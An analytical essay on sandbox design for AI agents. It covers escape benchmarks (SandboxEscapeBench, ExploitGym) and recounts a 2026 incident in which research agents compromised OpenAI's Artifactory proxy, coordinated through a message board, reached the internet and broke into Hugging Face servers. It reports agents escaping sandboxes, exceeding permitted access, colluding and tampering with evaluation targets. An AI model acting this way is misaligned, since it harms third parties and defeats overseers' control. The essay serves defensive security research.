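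Some of the movement would also have happened without Google. Contestants had already exploited nftables at Pwn2Own in 2022, before Google announced its restrictions, and *Clash, Burn, and Exploit* attributes the interest in nftables partly to features that had made it more complex. The skill needed to find such flaws has also changed. In July 2026 an intern at the security firm STAR Labs published another net/sched flaw, found with AI help. It was the intern's first work on the Linux kernel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*.

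The closure probably gave some protection against real attackers. Anyone who held a working io_uring exploit could no longer use it against Google's servers and had to find or buy another. But the bounty data don't show how long that took, and the contest results suggest that a well-motivated group could do so within weeks or months.

### Chrome and the Windows graphics calls

Attacks on browsers have had real victims. Chrome interprets each web page in a renderer, a sandboxed process with few rights. An attacker who takes over the renderer through a malicious page still has to escape the sandbox. On Windows, attackers often did this through win32k, a large part of the kernel that draws windows and graphics. Windows 8 let programs give up the system calls that lead to win32k, and Chrome's developers later made renderers do so.

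In March 2019 Google disclosed attacks that combined a flaw in Chrome with one in win32k, a part of the Windows kernel. Google had seen them only on Windows 7, where Chrome could not block calls to win32k. This is consistent with blocking being effective, but newer versions of Windows also had other protections against this type of flaw, which may explain the pattern instead.

Attackers still escaped Chrome's sandbox on newer systems by other routes. In October 2020 Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, reported an escape through the kernel's cryptography driver. The security company Kaspersky described attacks from April 2021 that went through the Windows file system, and attacks from March 2025 that avoided the kernel and used Chrome's own code for passing messages between processes. So the known attacks moved from win32k to other kernel code, and then to Chrome itself.

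We can't tell from these cases whether fewer attacks succeeded overall. Investigators see only the attacks they catch, and they have become better at catching them. In 2022 Chrome's security team suggested that known attacks on browsers were becoming more common partly because of the end of Flash, a browser plug-in that had been an easier target. If so, some attackers moved from Flash to Chrome, and the counts for Chrome could have risen even while closing win32k was preventing attacks.

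### Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, is an optional setting for people who might be targets of spyware. It closes many of the interfaces through which a stranger can send complicated data to a phone, blocking most types of message attachment, some web technologies and unsolicited invitations.

Lockdown Mode's published record is short but favourable. In April 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described an attack by the spyware company NSO Group that for a time triggered warnings on phones in Lockdown Mode. Citizen Lab had seen no case in which the attack succeeded against such a phone. In September 2023 it reported another NSO attack, which infected phones without any action by the user, and said Apple had confirmed that Lockdown Mode blocked it.

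The setting therefore protected users against two attacks that worked on other phones, which is more than the Chrome record can establish. It is harder to rule out that attackers switched to other targets. An attacker who cannot infect a journalist's phone might try the journalist's laptop or an editor's phone, and neither would appear in a record of attacks on Lockdown Mode. Few people use the setting, and those who do are probably careful in other ways, so the number of known infections among them could be low even if the setting did little. Spyware companies also have less reason to develop attacks for this small group than they would if every iPhone used the setting.

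### VPN gateways and firewalls

Many organisations' networks resemble a sandbox with one way out. They block outside connections to their internal computers except through a VPN gateway, a device that employees use to log in remotely. The gateway must be reachable from the internet, so attackers can send it requests at any time.

Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that 20% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, up 34% from the year before. Attackers targeted VPN gateways and other devices at the edge of the network in 22% of these cases, up from 3%. If those shares apply evenly, flaws in such devices started about 4.4% of all breaches (22% of 20%), up from roughly 0.45% a year earlier (3% of 15%).

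Attacks on gateways seem to have added to attacks on other software rather than replaced them. By the same arithmetic, the share of breaches that began with a flaw in other software rose slightly, from about 14.5% to 15.6%, when it should have fallen if attackers had simply switched to gateways. But these are shares of the breaches that Verizon's contributors recorded, so they don't show whether the total number of successful attacks went up or down.

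They also do not show that closing other services caused the rise. Several serious flaws in widely used gateways became public during the period, and one such flaw lets criminals attack thousands of organisations that use the same product. A gateway is also an attractive target because it handles logins and connects to the internal network. Without a gateway, organisations might have exposed a dozen internal services instead and suffered more breaches, but no incident dataset records what would have happened.

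The figures count more against the idea that a defender with one channel will guard it well. According to Verizon, organisations completely fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws it tracked over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it. A single channel gives the operator less to patch, but the operator still has to patch it, and Dinaburg's agent needed about 12 hours.

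## Tests of AI agents trying to leave a sandbox

Dinaburg's three escapes came from one agent on one machine, so they cannot show how often an agent would succeed or how much its budget matters. Benchmarks are better suited to measuring this, because researchers repeat the same attempts and count the successes. One is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

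### Eighteen containers with a known weakness

SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks. In each one, the researchers put an agent in a container with a known weakness and ask it to read a file on the host. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in the runtime, which starts each container and sets its privileges, and six concern the kernel. The agent has a command line and usually administrator rights inside the container. The researchers tell it that it has to escape, but not which weakness they chose.

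The "host" in these tests is a virtual machine that AISI describes as hardened. An agent that escapes the container can read the file, but a hypervisor still separates it from any real infrastructure.

A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated the tasks independently. Each pair of raters agreed on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, but their ratings never differed by more than two levels.

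In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two best.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Time a professional would need | Opus 4.5's successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Nearly all |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |

The "nearly all" follows from the model's overall success rate of 49%. (Marchand and colleagues later give this rate as 56%, possibly because they left out 13 attempts that errors had interrupted.) OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well, at 50%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 18% of the time.

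The easiest tasks represent operators' mistakes, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs. Careful configuration can prevent these mistakes, but the researchers point out that they are common in developers' tools and hastily built agent prototypes.

No model solved a task at the two hardest levels in this round. Each model made only about 25 attempts at those levels, too few to rule out a success rate of up to about 11%.

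Some models also stopped using their tools before their tokens ran out. GPT-5.2 did this in 92% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 always continued to the limit. Though newer than GPT-5, GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts. The researchers could not identify the cause of its lower score, but a model with the same skills and more persistence might well have done better. The persistent models' results are more relevant to an operator worried about an agent that never stops searching.

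### How success grows with the token budget

The average success rate across the tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, much as discoveries do in fuzzing. For example, a model that escaped in 30% of attempts with 100,000 tokens and 40% with a million would need about ten million to reach 50%.

This smooth average can hide sudden jumps in individual sandboxes. Suppose there are ten sandboxes, and an agent needs 100,000 tokens to escape from the first, 200,000 from the second, 400,000 from the third, and so on. Each doubling of the budget lets the agent escape from one more sandbox, so the average rises steadily. But someone who operates only the sixth sandbox sees only failures until the budget reaches 3.2 million tokens, when the agent escapes. An operator with one package proxy is in the same position but doesn't know the threshold. Marchand and colleagues similarly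 warn that a lack of successes at one budget does not rule out a weakness.

The tasks also differed in whether a longer attempt or another attempt was more useful. In some, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that the agent needed to do a minimum amount of work. In others, the successful attempts varied widely in length, so luck probably mattered more and several short attempts might be better than one long one. Limiting the length of each run but not the number of runs would therefore do little to prevent breaches in the second kind of task. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so money would not be much of an obstacle to repeated attempts.

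After publishing the first results, the researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. One of these, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks. Anthropic had announced it less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

Escaping at least once in five attempts is an easier standard than the success rates above. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts, or about 84%. But if a single breach would be a disaster, the easier standard is what matters. An agent that escapes in 40% of attempts has a 92% chance of escaping at least once in five.

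The newer models' success on the easier tasks kept rising with the logarithm of the budget until it reached 100%, but it levelled off on the harder ones, mainly because agents crashed their own sandboxes while trying to escape. Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts and between 47% and 65% of those by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. They usually happened early, and the agents then used up the rest of their tokens in sandboxes that no longer responded. The results therefore don't show whether the agents would have run out of useful things to try if their sandboxes had kept working.

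Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the agent's attempt and attract attention. But if the operator has the sandbox restart automatically and nobody investigates the crash, the agent loses little more than time.

In another benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), extra time helped a strong model much more than a weak one. *ExploitGym* gave agents an input that triggers a known flaw and asked them to turn it into an attack that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. With standard defences switched off and two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120.

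When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first 30 minutes, reaching about 15 successes, while Mythos Preview kept progressing well beyond two hours without clearly levelling off. An operator who watched Opus 4.6 fail for hours could easily conclude that a component had no usable flaws left, even though a better model was still finding ways to attack similar components. The noze article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later OpenAI model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview (157 successes).

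### Finding a weakness and using it

An agent has to find a weakness and then exploit it, and when an attempt fails, it may be unclear which step was too hard. Marchand and colleagues separated the two steps by repeating their tests with a hint that identified the weakness.

The hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness must have taken up much of their early effort. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5, probably because GPT-5 either found the weakness unaided or couldn't use it even when told. The researchers suggest another explanation, that exploring without a hint taught GPT-5 things about the sandbox that it needed later.

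The hint experiment is useful for the displacement question because it changes where the agent looks without changing what it can reach. Closing all the other interfaces also directs the agent's attention, but much more vaguely, because the agent then knows to search the proxy but not which of the proxy's functions has a flaw. If a precise hint only doubles an agent's success, closing the other interfaces should usually help it less.

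GPT-5's results also fit the theoretical argument that concentration stops mattering when an agent can make enough effort to search everything. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers tested only two models this way and all the agents, with or without hints, kept access to the whole sandbox.

### Ways out that nobody had planned

Each container in SandboxEscapeBench was meant to have one way out, and the researchers wrote a program for each task to confirm that it worked. During development, models found four unintended ways out. Two relied on settings in the surrounding virtual machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed all four and checked records of later escapes for other unintended ways out.

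These designers were specialists focused on escapes, and they still miscounted the ways out. An operator who says that a package proxy is an agent's only way out makes the same kind of claim, usually with less checking.

Narrowing an agent's access reduces risk less than it seems to if the operator has overlooked some interfaces. Suppose each interface has a 90% chance of being flawless, and the operator closes four of the five they know about. They believe the risk of a breach has fallen from 41% to 10%. If there are two more interfaces they don't know about, the risk has fallen from 52% to 27%. Closing the four was still worthwhile, but the remaining risk is almost three times what the operator believes.

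Agents in ExploitGym also often took unplanned routes. Mythos Preview obtained the secret that proves a successful attack in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it had not used the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks, 90 of them without using the given flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore left these cases out of the main success counts. In most of the cases they examined, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the original one. Occasionally it concluded that the original flaw was unusable and searched other parts of the software for a new one.

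This is close to what the displacement argument predicts, since an agent that cannot use one flaw looks for another. It also shows why removing code might help, because an agent can switch to a neighbouring flaw only if the neighbouring code is there. Wang and colleagues did not test smaller versions of the programs, so they could not say how many of the 69 attacks would have failed on those versions.

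A sandbox can also reveal more than its operator intends, even if the agent never escapes. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

### A network with no planted weakness

SandboxEscapeBench cannot show whether an agent would find a weakness that nobody had planted. AISI addressed this question in December 2026 with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), the network has stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately built-in route for an attacker. Security specialists reviewed the design, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time.

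OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 attempts it completed, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours mentioned in the title and cost about $50.

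Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small sample. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

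The error is another miscount. Specialists had carefully designed and reviewed this network, but it still exposed more to the agents than they thought.

Other conditions make it hard to apply the result to a sandbox with one permitted interface. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search. They had no internet access but could choose among several internal systems to attack. An agent behind a package proxy has only one network service to attack, and if that service is secure, the agent may have to attack the kernel or hypervisor instead.

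Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that some individual targets are still too hard for AI agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The agent that succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy can therefore still fail against a single well-chosen target, at least within the time and budget Irregular gave it.

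### What a test of narrowing would need

None of these tests varied the number of open interfaces while keeping everything else the same, although a few came close.

Edera, a company that sells isolation software, ran SandboxEscapeBench's scenarios on its own product, and its *Container Escape Benchmark* claims no escapes from a properly configured installation. The test changed the type of boundary but not the number of interfaces. The scenarios use weaknesses chosen to let an agent escape ordinary containers, so blocking them does not show how long an agent would need to find a flaw in Edera's software.

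ExploitGym has a setting that does change how much of the kernel an agent can reach, because it controls access to user namespaces, the feature for which Google reduces some of its bounties. When Wang and colleagues turned on the standard defences, the models' kernel successes fell from 36 to 12. But those defences also hide where the kernel sits in memory, so either measure could explain the fall. The researchers also repeated only the tasks a model had already solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would not have been repeated on a second attempt, even without the added defences.

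AISI tightened controls on its agents' internet access in 2026, after some of them had used the internet to act against real people during a cyber test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) also describes live monitoring of tests and changes to how the institute designs them. Because AISI introduced these measures together, a comparison of incidents before and after could not isolate the effect of restricting access.

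The displacement test for full and reduced software would also work for network services, and could reuse much of SandboxEscapeBench. Researchers would build a sandbox with five services, each containing one flaw of known difficulty, and give the same agent the same token budget under three conditions:

- All five services are open.
- Only one service is open, and the researchers choose each of the five in turn.
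- All five are open, but the agent receives a hint about which one to search.

More breaches of a service when it was the only one open would again indicate displacement, but narrowing would still be worthwhile if the agent escaped less often overall. The hint in the third condition leaves all the services open, so that condition would show how much of any change came from directing the agent's attention. The researchers could also merge the five services into one program to measure the effect of consolidation.

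The test would need more attempts than existing benchmarks use. Distinguishing a 40% escape rate from a 50% one by the usual statistical standards takes about 390 attempts per condition. With the 90 attempts per model in SandboxEscapeBench, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. At a dollar per attempt, the three conditions would cost about $1,200 for each model and token budget, though attempts with 100 million tokens would cost much more.

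The choice of flaws would also affect the results. All the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench have published explanations, some more than a decade old, which a model may have learned in training. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of attacking known flaws, but 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder, but such a large gap suggests that researchers should use flaws discovered after the model's training ended.

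## The OpenAI package proxy, May to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment attacked Artifactory, a package proxy made by the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own systems. The proxy had flaws nobody knew about. This was not a planned experiment, but OpenAI's technical report records when the agents got through, what they had tried before and how the company responded.

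OpenAI used network controls to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and to let staff trace each model's network activity. It allowed package downloads through Artifactory because some tasks needed them. But Artifactory also stored files that users uploaded, managed accounts, ran plug-ins, and had its own internet access for fetching packages. Many sandboxes shared one login to it.

### From a spreadsheet to an outage

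On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get internet access through Artifactory by server-side request forgery, which means making a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to write a file to Artifactory while trying.

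Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The shared login already let them store files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this.

On May 26, 18 days after the first attempt, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. Around this time, an internal team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board.

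On June 11, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model, which joined the search. It had access to Artifactory and could read what agents running earlier models had left there. This account comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The description matches the unreleased research model that drove most of the activity in July.

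On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory checked login tokens. The flaw let them turn their ordinary shared login into administrator access. Within three days they were running their own commands on the server through its plug-in feature.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

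The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. When responders examined it the next day, they found an unauthorised user, unauthorised plug-ins and other signs that somebody had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI acted on the breach, by then more than a week old, only because of the outage.

### Out again within two days

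OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. The company had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the functions that contained the known flaw and restricted the types of request agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that afternoon. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

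Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents working on those evaluations reached the internet through it. The evaluations had been off for much of that time, so these agents had been searching for 24 hours at most.

This search was much shorter than the 18-day one in May, but the two are not directly comparable because the July search involved more capable agents, and many more may have been running at once. OpenAI also notes that it had trained the research model during the period when agents had a message board and internet access through Artifactory. Anything the model had learned from using the board would have remained after the board was erased.

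The speed of the second escape fits the earlier point about changing testers. Years of ordinary use and testing may have left many flaws that the agents could easily find. If so, fixing one would have gained OpenAI little time, because the next would have been nearly as easy to find.

Once online, the agents looked for ExploitGym solutions on Hugging Face. They found users' credentials already exposed on the internet and combined them with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

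The agents also kept attacking Artifactory. On July 13 they took over the rebuilt server through another previously unknown flaw, in its code for handling Ruby packages. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, eleven and a half days after they regained internet access.

### Where the effort came from

According to the displacement argument, agents will try harder to get through the proxy when they have no other route. The May 8 agent did this when it attacked Artifactory because it could not open Google Drive. With ordinary internet access, it would have had much less reason to attack. But it would already have had the access the operator wanted to withhold, so closing the internet did not make that breach more likely.

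It is harder to say whether blocking internet access increased the danger to OpenAI's other systems. An agent that takes over a package proxy may gain credentials and internal connections that an ordinary web connection would not provide. Yet the agents kept attacking Artifactory after July 8, when they had internet access again. They were trying to pass their evaluation, and control of the server could help with that in other ways. On July 9, for example, an agent in one run tried to replace a stored copy of its target software with a version it controlled. Allowing internet access would therefore probably not have stopped the agents from attacking the proxy.

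Much of the pressure on the proxy came from the tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If we count each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks (198 / 0.93), including no more than about 15 of the 700 solved ones. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

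OpenAI believes that some of the tasks that no model had solved were impossible. An agent given an impossible task can keep working until its budget runs out, and once it has tried everything the operator intended, it has only the rest of its environment left to try. In this case effort shifted from the task to the sandbox, whereas the displacement argument describes a shift between interfaces. An operator could reduce the shift to the sandbox by checking tasks more carefully or giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

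Higher reasoning limits had a similar effect. OpenAI gave the agents a range of these limits, some far above what its customers can use, and found that participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort. Participation is not the same as a breach, and an agent that runs for longer also has more time to find the board by chance. Still, this is direct evidence that the agents directed additional effort at their environment as well as the task. The escape benchmarks could not show this because escaping was the task.

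The agents had also learned to look for unintended tools. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test social network, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

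OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. That caution seems right, since the company has not published a comparison with a model trained without such rewards. It does have evidence that the surrounding instructions matter, because the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

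JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the full chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour of work by one AI processor. That equals about 1,900 processors running day and night for the 66 days from May 8 to July 13. JFrog doesn't explain what the figure includes, and much of the computing probably went into the agents' assigned tasks, so it is better to treat the figure as an upper limit on the search effort. Even a small fraction of it would be far more computing than the one-dollar attempts in SandboxEscapeBench used.

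### What one agent found, others could use

OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work in isolation. Each had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes connected to the same proxy, where the agents could store data. At Black Hat, OpenAI's Eric Wallace said that an agent that finds a way through "can leave the door open for other agents" (IANS Research, *Black Hat*, 2026).

Researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation of the July events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most neither used the board nor took part in the attack.

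To see why sharing matters, suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out during their run. Even if they cannot communicate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup>, or about 70%. On average, only 1.2 agents would get out without communication, but all 1,200 might if they had a message board.

Sharing probably also raised the chance of the first success. An agent that finds half of a working attack can leave it for another agent to complete, so a search can continue after the run that began it ends. This undermines limits on the length of individual runs. If a hundred agents are each limited to a million tokens but keep good notes, together they can carry out something closer to one search of 100 million tokens, although they will duplicate some work and misunderstand some notes.

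The shared memory was also hard to erase. After the rebuild removed the first message board, agents created another within three days, and it did not require a login. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found material from the earlier attack in Artifactory's cache and used it to regain administrator access without having to find a new flaw. The next day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

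OpenAI quotes some agents that found the board, recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part. Their refusal offers limited protection when agents share a service, because it doesn't stop the others from using what they find. The hundredfold reduction from better instructions also offers limited protection. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so, and they could have shared their discoveries with one another.

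Separate proxies, or a shared proxy on which agents could not leave anything for others to read, would have prevented most of this, as the principle of least common mechanism suggests. The second option is harder than it sounds because a package cache has to store what its users have requested, and that stored data can carry information between agents.

### How single was the interface?

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21 and described the benchmark environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages through one proxy. This fairly describes the intended network route for ExploitGym, but it leaves out several other things that agents in the research environment could use.

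| Route | Who could use it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Web cache | Agents in some other workloads | On May 26, agents used it to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there |
| Parent virtual machine | Agents running in the sandbox above it | Two agents gained full control of it on July 9 |
| Host kernel beneath Artifactory | Agents that had taken over Artifactory | On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw to take over the host |

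The incident allows a rough comparison between the web cache and Artifactory, the package proxy. Agents with access to the web cache found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to run a small relay on that site, which could then fetch other pages for them. The report describes no flaw in the cache itself. According to OpenAI's timeline, 63 minutes passed between the first recorded download request in this episode and the relay's first successful response. Agents that had only Artifactory took 18 days to get from the first known attempt to a success, though they weren't searching continuously and had different tasks. If the comparison is valid, it favours closing the web cache, because the cache was an easier way out than the proxy.

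On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the one opening OpenAI had left in those controls. Without Artifactory, this agent would have had to defeat the controls themselves.

Artifactory itself was more than one interface. OpenAI's timeline includes a second instance in June. Each instance had functions for tokens, plug-ins and many kinds of package, and agents could try them all. The three flaws that OpenAI describes in most detail were in the token check, the Ruby package code and the storage of container images.

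The configuration may have made it larger still. The software site ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes link the critical chain of flaws to Anonymous Access, a setting that lets people use Artifactory without logging in. It is off by default, and JFrog recommends leaving it off. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this explanation, because from July 8 agents used parts of the rebuilt server without logging in. Removing the shared login would then have achieved less than OpenAI hoped, because agents no longer needed a login.

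If the setting was on, part of the blame belongs to the configuration rather than to the idea of a package proxy. But switching it off would not have fixed everything, because the June 26 attack started from a valid login, and one of the many further advisories JFrog published in August covers a flaw that could give strangers an anonymous user's token even with the setting off.

### Which mistake mattered most?

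People have drawn different lessons from the incident. OpenHands concluded that the agents should not have had any outbound path. This would have been more practical for ExploitGym than for most workloads because its set of tasks is fixed. OpenAI could have installed the likely packages in advance and accepted lower scores when an agent needed an unusual tool. Removing the outbound path would have closed the route that agents used on July 8. This approach would have worked less well for training runs that cover thousands of different programming tasks, and the first breach happened in training.

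Another view is that a package proxy was reasonable, but Artifactory was too large and OpenAI trusted it too much. The flaws in Artifactory are good evidence for this. JFrog published 13 Artifactory advisories on July 27. Four concern flaws that could let the server send requests to unintended addresses, and three of those are in code for particular formats (Terraform, Ansible and Cargo). Others concern faulty checks on permissions and tokens. JFrog does not attribute all 13 to OpenAI's agents, and a smaller proxy could also have had flaws. But an agent that needs only Python packages can use a proxy without Cargo support, which removes the risk of a flaw in that code.

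The trust placed in Artifactory mattered at least as much as its size. Artifactory needed the internet only to download packages, but once agents could control its requests, they used it to reach a public bug tracker and many other sites. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only the registries it served, as GitLab recommends, would have blocked most of those requests. It would not have stopped an agent from abusing an approved registry, and an agent with administrator rights might still have attacked neighbouring internal systems. It was still probably the easiest change that could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it did not require anyone to find the flaws first.

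JFrog instead argues that remediation speed is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog sells the product that had the flaws, so it has an interest in shifting attention from the number of flaws to the quality of the repair. The timeline also counts against its argument. If the patched system is the one that OpenAI brought online on July 6, agents got through it in about two days using a flaw that had no patch.

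The argument is stronger if it is about how quickly the operator stops the agents. OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised internet access in late May, about 40 days before it took Artifactory offline, and had another warning on June 27. If OpenAI had stopped the runs on either occasion and found out how the agents communicated, it would have interrupted the search, whatever flaws remained. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

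OpenAI's slow response explains how long the agents had to exploit their access, but not why they got out. In July, the first successful attack on a Hugging Face server came three days after the agents regained internet access. Somebody watching them could have used that time to intervene. OpenAI had the kind of choke point that *Building Internet Firewalls* recommends, but failed to notice for days at a time that agents were using it to exchange messages and browse the internet.

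The proxy's size and the trust placed in it seem to explain the breach best, and the slow response explains much of the damage. Removing the proxy would have dealt with both on the network side, but would also have stopped the work that needed it.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs, required every workload in the research environment to run in a small virtual machine, and at first gave those workloads no outbound network access. It also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it from the environment.

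OpenAI's permanent design has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster of machines. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a particular agent, the chance that both fail is 1% when the failures are independent, but could still be 10% when both layers depend on the same flawed component. OpenAI therefore also wants to prevent workloads, and any services they take over, from changing their own network boundaries.

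Two layers would not have helped in July if both had made an exception for Artifactory. The new design also requires that supporting services not offer a less protected way around the boundary. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except that they may use a cached internet-access service for specific workflows. OpenAI has thus kept the idea of a single permitted interface, but it has replaced a large commercial product with a service over which it presumably has more control, and put more layers behind it. Whether this is safer depends on how much code the new service has and what an agent could reach after taking it over. OpenAI has not published enough about the service to tell.

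OpenAI is also trying to detect a search before it succeeds. It is adding decoys that raise an alarm, and it now uses automated monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models during training and evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert might still have come after the agents had left the sandbox, so it would have limited the damage but not necessarily prevented the first breach.

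The company is also trying to reduce searching by training models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. At the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, while it tested these measures on smaller runs.

### Other agents behind narrow interfaces

Anthropic describes a similar escape in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model was in a sandbox that was supposed to allow access to only a few chosen services. A simulated user asked it to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model developed a multi-step attack that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher. The case shows that the model could escape such a sandbox, but not whether it would have tried without being asked.

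A similar but smaller incident happened in April 2026, when the investment firm a16z crypto tested whether an agent could reproduce past attacks on financial software. The agent got its blockchain data from a local server that the researchers had set to a date before the attack. The agent used the server's administrative functions to load later data that revealed the answer. As with the message board in Artifactory, the agent didn't need to exploit an unknown flaw, because the permitted service could do more than the researchers had intended.

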